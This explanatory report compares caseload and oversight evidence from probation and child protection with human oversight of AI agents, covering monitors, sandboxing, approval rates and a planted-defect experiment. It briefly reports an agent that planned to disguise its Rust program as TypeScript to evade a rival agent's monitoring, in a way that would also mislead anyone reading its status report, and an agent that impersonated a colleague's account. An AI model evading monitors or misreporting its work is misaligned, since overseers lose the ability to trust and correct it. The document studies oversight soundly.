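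Teams in Wales tried a different routine, meeting briefly each morning while managers kept one hour a day free for consultations. Before a consultation, officers had to set out the situation, the background, their own assessment and a recommendation. Managers said officers brought them fewer concerns and had thought them through better. Staff liked the system, but inspectors wanted a full evaluation. Later inspections summarised in the inspectorate's 2026 annual report still found weak analysis and poor public protection in Wales. The new consultations had not been enough to fix these problems, although the results might have been worse without them.

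Management oversight has not clearly improved since. In the West Midlands, 80 cases needed it because of the risks or the officer's inexperience, and in 49 of them it was ineffective or absent. In another region, HM Inspectorate of Probation found it insufficient, ineffective or absent in more than three-quarters of cases. Managers were often inexperienced too, and West Midlands inspectors doubted that all of them knew what good work looked like.

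### Poor assessments despite manageable workloads

If overload were the main reason for missed signs, units with lighter workloads should assess risk much better. Stockton and Hartlepool is a useful test because staff there generally described their workloads as manageable when inspectors visited in June 2025. The average workload had been stable for about a year. Probation officers were working at capacity on average, while the less qualified probation services officers had a good deal of time to spare. Excluding trainees, the unit had 58 officers of both grades for 1,713 cases, or about 30 cases each, well below the 50 at which inspectors had earlier reported a fall in quality.

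Yet officers had assessed the risk of harm sufficiently in only 33% of the 45 cases inspected, and management oversight was ineffective in 69%. The sample is small, but the true share of sufficient risk assessments is probably still below half. Managers also had time for their staff, and officers reported regular supervision, but inspectors found that it often dealt with process and gave too little guidance.

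Two of the larger regions have a similar mismatch between workload and results:

| Area | Workload | Risk assessment sufficient | Management oversight inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton and Hartlepool | Largely manageable, according to staff | 33% | 69% |
| South Central | "Not unreasonable" on official measures, but many staff disagreed | 34% | Almost two-thirds |
| West Midlands | High in places, but a model suggested that minimum public protection work was achievable | 49% | 61% |

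The official measures in South Central and the model in the West Midlands are weak evidence that staff had enough time, because the service's national timings turned out to be far too low. The evidence from Stockton and Hartlepool is stronger because staff there agreed that they had enough time.

Inspectors judged that 82% of assessments there paid enough attention to engaging the person on probation, and the same share dealt properly with the causes of offending. Officers did good work helping people to change but were much worse at identifying whom those people might hurt. Their spare capacity had not improved risk assessment because they lacked detailed information from police and children's services, and often didn't press for it.

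A manageable workload was clearly not enough to stop this unit missing warning signs, but one unit can't show that workload is unimportant. The same officers might have done worse with 60 cases each, and HM Inspectorate of Probation reports that high workloads elsewhere cut supervision teams off from colleagues who could have helped them manage risk.

### Hindsight and the missing denominator

Reviews of disasters tend to exaggerate how obvious the warning signs were. Knowing how something ended makes people judge that ending to have been more predictable, an effect called hindsight bias.

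Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told a second group that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had the same information about the earlier risk. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the second thought the city should have taken it. People who review a death also know the outcome, unlike the officer who wrote the original assessment.

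The other problem is that a review of disasters leaves out the cases that had the same warning signs but did not end in disaster. The value of five referrals about one child as a warning depends on how many other children had five referrals and came to no serious harm, however damning the referrals look after her death. Similarly, when the average probation officer is over capacity, most reviews of serious offences will find an overloaded officer, even if the overload made no difference.

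For risk assessment it is possible to put in a rough denominator. The 872 notifications in 2024–25 equal about 0.36% of the 244,209 people under supervision in June 2025. The service had assessed risk inaccurately in 91% of the reviewed cases, but inspectors of ordinary cases had found inadequate assessments in 72%. Applied to 100,000 people, those figures give:

| Risk assessment | People | Charged with a serious further offence | Rate |
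|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 72,000 | 325 | About 1 in 220 |
| Adequate | 28,000 | 32 | About 1 in 870 |

On these numbers, people with poor assessments were about four times as likely to face such a charge. That ratio could easily be too high. The two sets of inspectors used different tests, and those examining serious offences knew the outcome, which may have made them stricter. Dangerous people may also be harder for officers to assess, which would explain some of the poor assessments. In most years, only 50 to 60% of notifications lead to a conviction for a serious further offence.

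The table also shows that more than 99% of poor assessments were not followed by a charge. An officer could skip checks for a whole career without seeing a disaster, and would conclude from experience that the checks hardly matter.

Routine inspections avoid much of the problem with hindsight because inspectors choose cases without regard to their outcomes. In the West Midlands, for example, inspectors examined cases that had started during the same two weeks in May 2025. Such inspections give better evidence of how often officers miss things, while reviews of disasters give more detail about how a particular sign was missed. A company that investigates only its AI agents' serious failures will learn how warning signs were missed in those cases, but not how often they are missed overall.

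### Why people miss rare targets

Even a careful person with enough time misses more when there is seldom anything to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Participants looked for a tool in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, a task designed to resemble screening luggage with an X-ray machine. The researchers varied how often a tool was present:

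| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools were no harder to see in the last condition, but after a long run of pictures with no tools, people gave up searching sooner. In later experiments, people also became less willing to call an ambiguous object a target. Both responses are sensible when targets are rare, because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, but they are dangerous if a miss means a bomb on an aircraft.

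Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned the result in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). They suspected that people had got so used to pressing the "no" key that they sometimes pressed it before they could stop themselves. When participants could correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. But in other experiments with harder pictures, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Wolfe and colleagues also found in 2007 that making people search more slowly did not solve the problem.

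The effect also occurs in real screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. In a separate study that Wolfe and colleagues published the same year, newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

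Radiologists in the special session of the mammogram study knew they were taking part in research and may have tried harder. The laboratory experiments don't have that problem, and their results agree with the mammogram study's.

Applying the effect to probation takes more caution, because an officer reads files and talks to people rather than searching a picture, and many warning signs are common. Police reports of domestic abuse are frequent, for example, but few precede a murder, and an officer who has read hundreds that didn't may come to treat the next one as routine. That would fit the inspectors' complaints about optimism and lack of curiosity, but none of these inspections tested it.

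Checking an AI agent's work is often closer to the laboratory task, because the overseer looks through a series of similar items for an occasional fault. The effect would then make overseers miss a larger share of faults as agents improve, even if they didn't over-trust automated output. Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 actions and misses faults at the rates Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found. If 10% of the actions are faulty, the overseer misses 160 of 1,000 faults. If better agents cut the faulty share to 1%, the overseer misses 30 of 100. Fewer faults get through, but 30 is almost twice the 16 a manager would expect if missed faults fell tenfold along with total faults.

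## How well people oversee AI agents

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* says that one person has usually worked with one agent at a time, and that this is changing. Anthropic sells tools for running agents in teams, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. But it has also published accounts of projects with far more agents than people, which give some idea of what the people checked.

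### From a few dozen agents to a thousand

In August 2026, Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, says the work took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that software can verify. Someone reading ten lines a minute, full time, would need about 11 years to finish.

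People checked very little of the agents' work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* refers to a small team rather than one researcher. It says that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. Agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. Anthropic then shared the finished proof with the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said it assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

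Lean made this safe. The most important thing for a person to check was the one-line statement. If that statement is right and Lean accepts the proof, mistakes along the way may have wasted time but can't have made the result wrong.

In a later experiment that Martin describes, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof. Lean checks a proof but not what an agent does to its computer while writing it, so Anthropic added other controls. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

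Two other projects relied on different checks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws.

| Project | Agents | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|
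| First Fermat proof | Dozens | Lean |
| Second Fermat proof | 1,000 | Lean |
| Compiler | 16 | Whether it could build the Linux operating system |
| Security flaws | 45 | Other agents, with one agent making the final decision |

The checks get weaker further down the table. A compiler that builds Linux correctly may still mistranslate another program. Agents that check each other may miss the same errors, especially if they run on the same model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. That was harmless, but it suggests that a reviewing agent could easily repeat the error of the agent it reviews.

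Large teams of agents can do badly where no good automatic test exists. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a fantasy game. The games had baffling interfaces and did not run at a playable speed. Putting one agent in charge as "CEO" made little difference. Anthropic concluded that models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work.

These projects show that one person can be responsible for a very large number of agents when a reliable test does most of the checking. They don't show how many agents a typical worker oversees, because they are showcases from a company that develops agents. Microsoft's count of active agents doesn't show this either, because it leaves out how many people are watching them.

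### What developers do to keep an agent on track

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's complete check, so developers have to find other ways to oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. They found four kinds of oversight:

- **Setting limits beforehand.** Developers write standing instructions for the agent or list things it must never delete.
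- **Planning together.** The developer and the agent agree on an approach and divide the task into small parts.
- **Live monitoring.** The developer watches the agent work and stops it if it goes wrong.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** The developer reads the code, runs tests or asks for changes.

The first two take time before the agent has done anything, so a count of reviews or approvals would miss that time. The earlier example of the capacity formula also left it out. If planning adds 10 minutes per agent per hour to the 7 minutes in that example, the overseer can handle two agents instead of five.

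Developers rarely monitored agents live. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. One developer also saw little use in correcting an agent during a run, saying that it rarely got back on track and that it was easier to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers who did notice trouble during a run often relied on rough cues, such as an agent taking unusually long.

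Such cues can be useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone who checked on it after ten minutes would have seen that something was wrong.

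Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that a person checking partway through could have prevented some failures. But an AI model did the analysis, and the study included no human overseers. It also covered only failed runs, so it didn't measure how often successful runs contain similar warning signs. If they often do, an overseer who investigated every sign would face many false alarms.

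### Shortcuts in reviewing code

Developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. Some were very thorough, including one who said, "I read every single line", because colleagues relied on that developer's understanding of the code. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Reviewing was hard partly because developers had not written the code, and partly because they had to reread all of it after an agent fixed a problem, since the agent might have changed something else.

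Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
| Skimming the code, summary or explanation | The summary is wrong or the fault is in a detail |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

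The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody could review all the work in full. That is reasonable, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Passed tests are good evidence if someone has checked what the tests cover. Trusting an agent because a subject is unfamiliar is much riskier, since the developer is then least able to notice an error. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, read every line of a feature written in it, found that they "looked legit", and released it.

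Skimming is also risky when the information comes from the agent itself. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. One agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. This would also have fooled a person who looked only at the status report.

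One developer gave the same instructions to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. This check is useful if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but much less so if both run on the same or similar models.

The interviews are better evidence of what developers do than of how well it works. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when developers were mostly giving agents small tasks. As newer agents work for longer, live monitoring may become more important and line-by-line review less practical.

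### What an approval rate can't show

A company can easily count how often people approve agents' requests, but a very high approval rate doesn't show whether they are paying attention. The rate would be high if people had stopped paying attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue", but also if they were carefully reviewing a good agent's requests.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a person should refuse 30 of them:

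| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the 30 bad requests | 30 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | About 1 | 97% |
| Refuses half the bad requests and no others | 15 | 98.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |

The best reviewer and one who chooses at random can have the same approval rate. If the agent improves until only 3 requests in 1,000 are bad, the best reviewer will approve 99.7% of requests, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything.

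The share of agents that people allow to run without asking permission is just as ambiguous, because a company-wide figure would combine careless uses with sensible ones. It may be careless to let an agent change a payment system without asking, but sensible to let it change a prototype that nobody else will use.

Other records are more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It acknowledges that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. Shorter reviews could also mean that a reviewer has become more skilled. Deliberately planting faults avoids that ambiguity by showing whether the reviewer catches them.

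### An experiment with hidden faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people oversaw a coding agent by planting defects in some of its code. Each participant completed six short Python tasks, one at a time, by asking the agent to write a function. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks.

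Participants' work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions said the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

They found and fixed only 39% of the silent defects. The rate varied widely between tasks, but their average confidence that the finished code met all the requirements did not:

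| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
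| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

These percentages are rough because each task had about 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for Conflicts runs from almost 0 to 38%, and the one for Billing from 43% to 95%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the easiest and hardest defects is probably real.

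When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed few of the defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, but their confidence barely changed in the second round.

### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, they did something beyond running the required checks. The trouble was what they chose to look at:

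| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all. The biggest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran the example they had been given or told the agent to "check" its code. These checks often failed to reveal the defect. The billing code, for instance, ignored refunds, so an example without a refund would give the right answer every time. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero.

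Extra time helps overseers mainly when they know what to test. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, but part of the difference is probably the time they spent repairing the code after finding the defect. The tasks that took longest also did not have the best results. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on Conflicts and 6.1 on Billing, yet caught far more defects in Billing.

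Programming skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests a company shouldn't choose overseers simply because they use agents a lot.

Participants improved from fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Seeing their first-round results may have helped, as one participant said it did, but practice may have helped too. The study had no group that continued without feedback, so it is not possible to separate the two effects.

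An obvious failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious defect, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success can restore an overseer's trust.

Detection in real work could be better or worse than 39%. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check serious work more carefully. But two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, and the rare-target effect suggests that if faults were less common, people would miss a larger share of them. Real projects are also much larger than a single function.

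Even so, participants missed most of the silent defects while overseeing one agent on one task at a time, about the lightest caseload possible. Reducing the number of agents per person, even to one, will therefore not guarantee good oversight.

### How much of this is automation bias?

Automation bias is over-reliance on a system's output. It is closely related to complacency, which means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable. A developer who accepts an agent's false claim that a file is safe to delete may be showing automation bias. A developer who has stopped reading the agent's claims after a month without problems has become complacent.

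Some participants in the experiment showed reasoning consistent with automation bias. One ran the tests and the required checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The instructions had stated that passing did not prove the solution was correct.

But the experiment can't show how much of the 61% failure rate was due to automation bias, because everyone who received a silent defect also saw the checks pass. To measure the bias, researchers would have to give some people the same code without a reassuring test result, or tell them that a person had written it. Some of the defects were simply hard to find. The one in Conflicts was a comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which a reviewer could easily miss in a colleague's code.

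Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, but that comparison doesn't isolate automation bias either, because the failed check removed the false reassurance and the comment also described the problem, which left participants less to find.

The remedy depends on why people miss faults. If a passing check reassures them, the company could hide the result until they have judged the work themselves. If they don't know which cases to test, hiding the result won't help much, and they need training or better tests.

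### When there is too much to review

The participants could take their time, but an overseer with many agents often can't, a problem Reid and colleagues describe as oversight saturation. Handovers between agents add to the problem, because an overseer may read every log separately and still not understand how the agents reached a decision.

Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what overseers catch under their normal load with what reviewers find when they have enough time and resources. This would show whether overseers miss faults because they have too much work or for another reason, as in the 36-person experiment. Suppose overseers normally catch 40% of faults. If they catch 80% of similar faults when they have plenty of time, the company should give them fewer agents or fewer reviews. If they catch only 45%, more time won't solve the problem, and the company should improve its tests,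 its training or its choice of overseers.

Reid and colleagues also warn that people may gradually lose the skills they need for oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* goes further, arguing that the way companies design agents makes human oversight worse.

First, the person using an agent usually has to oversee it too. They want the task finished, but they also have to read long, fast-moving logs and judge whether each action is safe. Second, the more work the agent does, the less practice the person gets. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony" of industrial automation in 1983, in which operators lose the skills they need on the rare occasions when it fails. Third, developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of the agent. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident, simplified summaries over ones that help people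 find mistakes.

Each step is plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others. The paper cites the interviews with developers as evidence that people take shortcuts, but Samir Passi is an author of both, so the two are not fully independent. Much of its evidence that skills decline comes from other forms of automation and from people's own accounts, and one study it cites measured brain activity in people writing essays. The training loop is a possibility inferred from how developers train models. A direct test of skill loss would compare the same overseers' detection rates before and after several months of supervising agents.

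The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but argues that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out. The 36-person experiment partly supports both views. Participants got better at catching silent defects between rounds, so people can learn to do it. But those who had used agents more were no better at it, so using agents may not teach people much unless they also find out what they missed.

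A stronger objection is that better tools can take over checks that people do badly. The paper agrees that better tools are necessary but argues that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely, and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue or make up for a lack of expertise. This reply works well for tools that give the overseer more to read, but less well for tools that verify the result themselves. In the Fermat project, people were almost entirely uninvolved, and Lean checked the proof far more reliably than they could have.

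Participants in the coding experiment also had an automatic check, but it covered only part of what the code had to do, and many of them relied on it as if it covered everything. Someone still has to decide whether a check covers what matters, and this takes much of the same expertise as reviewing the work.

### What happens with more agents per person

The coding experiment gave every participant one agent, and the interviews did not measure missed faults, so neither can show how fault detection changes when one person oversees five agents instead of one. The drone simulation behind the fan-out estimates measured delays in responding, which is a different problem from approving faulty work.

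As a rough illustration using times from the coding experiment, suppose each agent completes one task an hour, and an overseer has 35 usable minutes in that hour and spends one minute keeping track of each agent. The overseer has time for five agents at 5.8 minutes per task, the average when participants missed the defect, but only about three at 10.8 minutes, the average when they fixed it. These times include instructing the agent and repairing the code as well as reviewing it, so they can't be used to set a ratio. In this example, though, a company could assign each overseer about two more agents by allowing only as much time per task as participants spent when they missed the defect.

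Asking workers who already run several agents how many they can manage could help measure stress, interruptions and time spent. But their answers would be poor evidence of how many faults they miss, because people in the experiment were usually confident even when they had just missed one.

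## Sorting cases by risk in probation and child protection

People supervised under the same average caseload can get very different amounts of attention. Suppose ten probation officers supervise 1,000 people and each officer has 25.2 usable hours a week. If every officer takes 100 people, each person gets about 15 minutes a week. The service could instead give two officers 400 low-risk people each and divide the other 200 people among the remaining eight officers. The low-risk people would then get less than 4 minutes each and the others about an hour, but the average caseload would still be 100.

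This is triage, which means sorting cases by risk so that some get close attention and others little or none. It usually takes four steps:

1. The agency calculates a score from past records to estimate how likely each case is to go badly.
2. A threshold divides the scores into groups.
3. Each group gets a set level of supervision.
4. A rule moves people back to closer supervision if something changes.

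The last step matters because the score describes the past. Someone with a low score may lose a job or start using drugs, and an officer who sees that person twice a year probably won't notice. The rule therefore has to rely on information from other sources, such as news of an arrest.

New York City's probation department eventually sorted up to 70% of people into low-risk supervision, according to Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010) in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*. These people checked in once a month at a machine similar to an ATM, which took about four minutes. Low-risk caseloads rose from 283 people per officer to 492. Arrests of low-risk people later fell, but the city had no comparison group, so they might have fallen anyway.

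### The Philadelphia trial

Philadelphia's probation department tested sorting cases by risk before adopting it. Its policy had been to see almost everyone about once a month, whatever their risk. In 2007 it asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to identify people it could safely see less often.

The researchers used a random forest, a statistical model made up of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by a series of questions about their record and then predicts what the person will do. They built the model from more than 30,000 earlier cases and counted someone as low risk if more than half the trees predicted that outcome.

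"Low risk" meant that the person was forecast not to be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years of starting supervision. Lesser crimes didn't count. The people in the trial had 21 past charges on average, and nearly 29% had been charged with a serious offence before. The department set the threshold so that 61% of its caseload fell into the low-risk group.

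In two regions of the city, the model classified 2,859 people as low risk. The department removed those who were about to finish supervision, belonged to specialist units or faced court over a new arrest, which left 1,559. The researchers randomly assigned 800 of them to low-intensity supervision and 759 to standard supervision. Officers providing standard supervision did not know which of their cases were in the trial.

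Two officers took about 400 low-intensity cases each. They scheduled one office visit and one phone call every six months, and tested for drugs only if a court had ordered it. Anyone arrested for a new crime went back to standard supervision. If someone had no contact for six months, the officer issued an arrest warrant, but could withdraw it without penalty if the person came in voluntarily.

| | Low-intensity | Standard |
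|---|---|---|
| Average caseload of the person's officer | 323 | 135 |
| Office visits per year | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Charged with any new offence within a year | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Charged with a new serious offence | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Held in the local jail | 15.0% | 16.5% |

None of the differences in charges or jail was statistically significant. When the researchers extended the follow-up to 18 months, they again found no increase in reoffending.

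The department's own evaluation, *The APPD Randomized Controlled Trial in Low Risk Supervision* (Ahlman and Kurtz, 2008), also found that officers issued warrants for 7.6% of the low-intensity group because they had stopped reporting, compared with 11.7% of the standard group. As in the trials of intensive supervision, the gap may reflect the rules more than people's behaviour, since the low-intensity group had fewer appointments to miss and six months to get back in touch.

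The trial found no significant difference, but it may have missed a small one. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.142 standard deviations, which is roughly equivalent to the share of people facing a new charge each year rising from 15% to 20%. It could easily have missed a rise from 15% to 18%, or 24 more people in a group of 800. A large increase in serious offences is unlikely, because a 95% confidence interval calculated from the trial's figures runs from about 3 percentage points lower under low-intensity supervision to almost no difference.

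The cut in supervision was also smaller than the caseloads suggest. Visits lasted about 15 minutes, so going from 4.5 to 2.4 a year removed only about half an hour of meetings per person. Nearly 18% of the low-intensity group turned out to be ineligible and stayed under standard supervision or soon returned to it. Barnes and colleagues rightly kept them in their original group for the analysis, but this further reduced the difference between the groups. The trial supports reducing light supervision of low-risk people to very light supervision, but it doesn't show that agencies can safely stop supervising them.

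The trial provides no evidence about high-risk people, because the model had excluded them. Seeing them less often might be dangerous. The trial also didn't test whether spending the saved time on them would reduce crime. Barnes and colleagues say that this needs a separate experiment, and the city's later trial with high-risk people found no reduction in crime.

A company could test lighter oversight of AI agents in the same way, by choosing agents that do low-risk work and randomly giving half of them less review. It would then have to check both groups' work equally closely, or the agents with less review would appear to have improved.

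### A cut without a trial

England and Wales reduced supervision nationwide without a trial like Philadelphia's. In April 2024 the prison and probation agency introduced Probation Reset, partly to offset the extra work from releasing prisoners early. Officers generally stopped contact with people for the last third of their supervision. Some people were exempt, including those at very high risk of causing serious harm.

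Reset depends mainly on how much of the supervision period has passed, whereas Philadelphia forecast each person's risk. The last third of a 12-week supervision period begins after week eight. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National inspection April 2025* (2025) covered 165 cases, and in eight of them Reset had suspended supervision within the first eight weeks, when officers may still be getting to know the person.

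According to the National Audit Office, the agency's data show that workloads fell and that officers increased contact with very-high-risk people by around 15 to 20%, so some of the time saved went to the people it was meant for. But the auditors concluded that Reset "did not sufficiently reduce workloads" for probation officers, the qualified staff who handle the higher-risk cases. In 10 of the 12 regions, these officers were still working above 100% of capacity on average, and the tool that measured this underestimated how long tasks take. Inside Time was somewhat more critical than the auditors, reporting that Reset had not significantly freed up staff time.

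Cutting contact with low-risk people may save little time because their cases take little time to begin with. Suppose an officer spends 60 minutes a week on each of 20 higher-risk people and 10 minutes on each of 30 lower-risk people, a total of 25 hours and almost all of the officer's usable time. The officer then stops contact with 10 of the lower-risk people, but each still takes 3 minutes a week. This saves 70 minutes a week, or three and a half more minutes for each higher-risk person. The example includes some remaining work because officers told the auditors that suspended cases still required tasks such as enforcement.

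Even that saving may not free time for anyone else if the officer is overloaded. An officer at 118% of capacity, the national average before Reset, has about 270 minutes more work each week than time to do it, so saving 70 minutes only reduces the excess.

Reset may also save time for the wrong staff. Less qualified officers supervise low- and medium-risk people, while only qualified probation officers can take high-risk cases. An hour saved for a less qualified officer can therefore help a high-risk person only indirectly, for example if that officer takes over a medium-risk case from a qualified colleague. The agency plans to move more medium-risk cases this way.

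Meanwhile, the share of people in the community rated as high or very high risk rose from 12% in June 2021 to 22% in December 2024.

As of October 2025 the agency had not evaluated how Reset affected rehabilitation or public safety. By then it had introduced another cut, Impact, which ends supervision after 16 weeks for people with a lower risk of reoffending and harm. Rowley's *Safeguarding adults at risk of harm supervised by the Probation Service* summarises an inspectorate report which warned that officers must also identify dangers to the people they supervise, and plan for those dangers before contact ends.

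### Screening calls in Allegheny County

In child protection, triage begins when an agency decides which reports to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model to help with this since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. State law requires the county to investigate every report in the category that covers abuse. For the rest, mostly allegations of neglect, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate.

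Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's linked records, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county couldn't check whether they had looked. They also rarely found out what happened to the families they turned away, so they had few chances to learn from mistakes.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool draws on the same records, which cover earlier child protection reports, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth, and include everyone named in the report. The model does not use race. For each child in the home, it estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal within two years. It converts this risk to a score from 1 to 20, and the family's result depends on the highest-scoring child.

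What the screener sees depends on the score and the children's ages. The rules have changed over time, but one version worked like this:

| Family | What the screener sees | Default | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice without a number | Investigate | A supervisor |
| Score below 11, with no child under 12 | A low-risk notice without a number | Don't investigate | The screener |
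| All others | The score | None | Not applicable |

Investigating a low-scoring family is therefore easier than turning away a high-scoring one. The staff who investigate never see the score, so it can't directly influence what they conclude.

### What the evaluations found

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) was the first evaluation. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes the gain in accuracy as "moderate". The evaluation had limited statistical power because it covered only about the first 17 months.

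Rittenhouse and colleagues had more data, with 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that screeners were free to turn away. They compared mistakes before and after the county introduced the tool:

| Per 1,000 reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child entered foster care within six months (White) | 15 | 12 |
| The same (Black) | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months (White) | 370 | 356 |
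| The same (Black) | 428 | 412 |

Both kinds of mistake became less common, which suggests that screeners were choosing better, not just investigating more or fewer families. The measures are imperfect because an investigation can help a family even if the child stays at home, and the figures include a missed case only if the county later finds the danger and removes the child.

The tool also seems to have reduced racial disparities. Before it was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among similar reports with the same score, it reduced a gap of 6.4 points by about half. The gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, but that estimate is less certain. The overall gap in investigations, measured yearly, fell sharply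 at first and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among the highest-scoring families.

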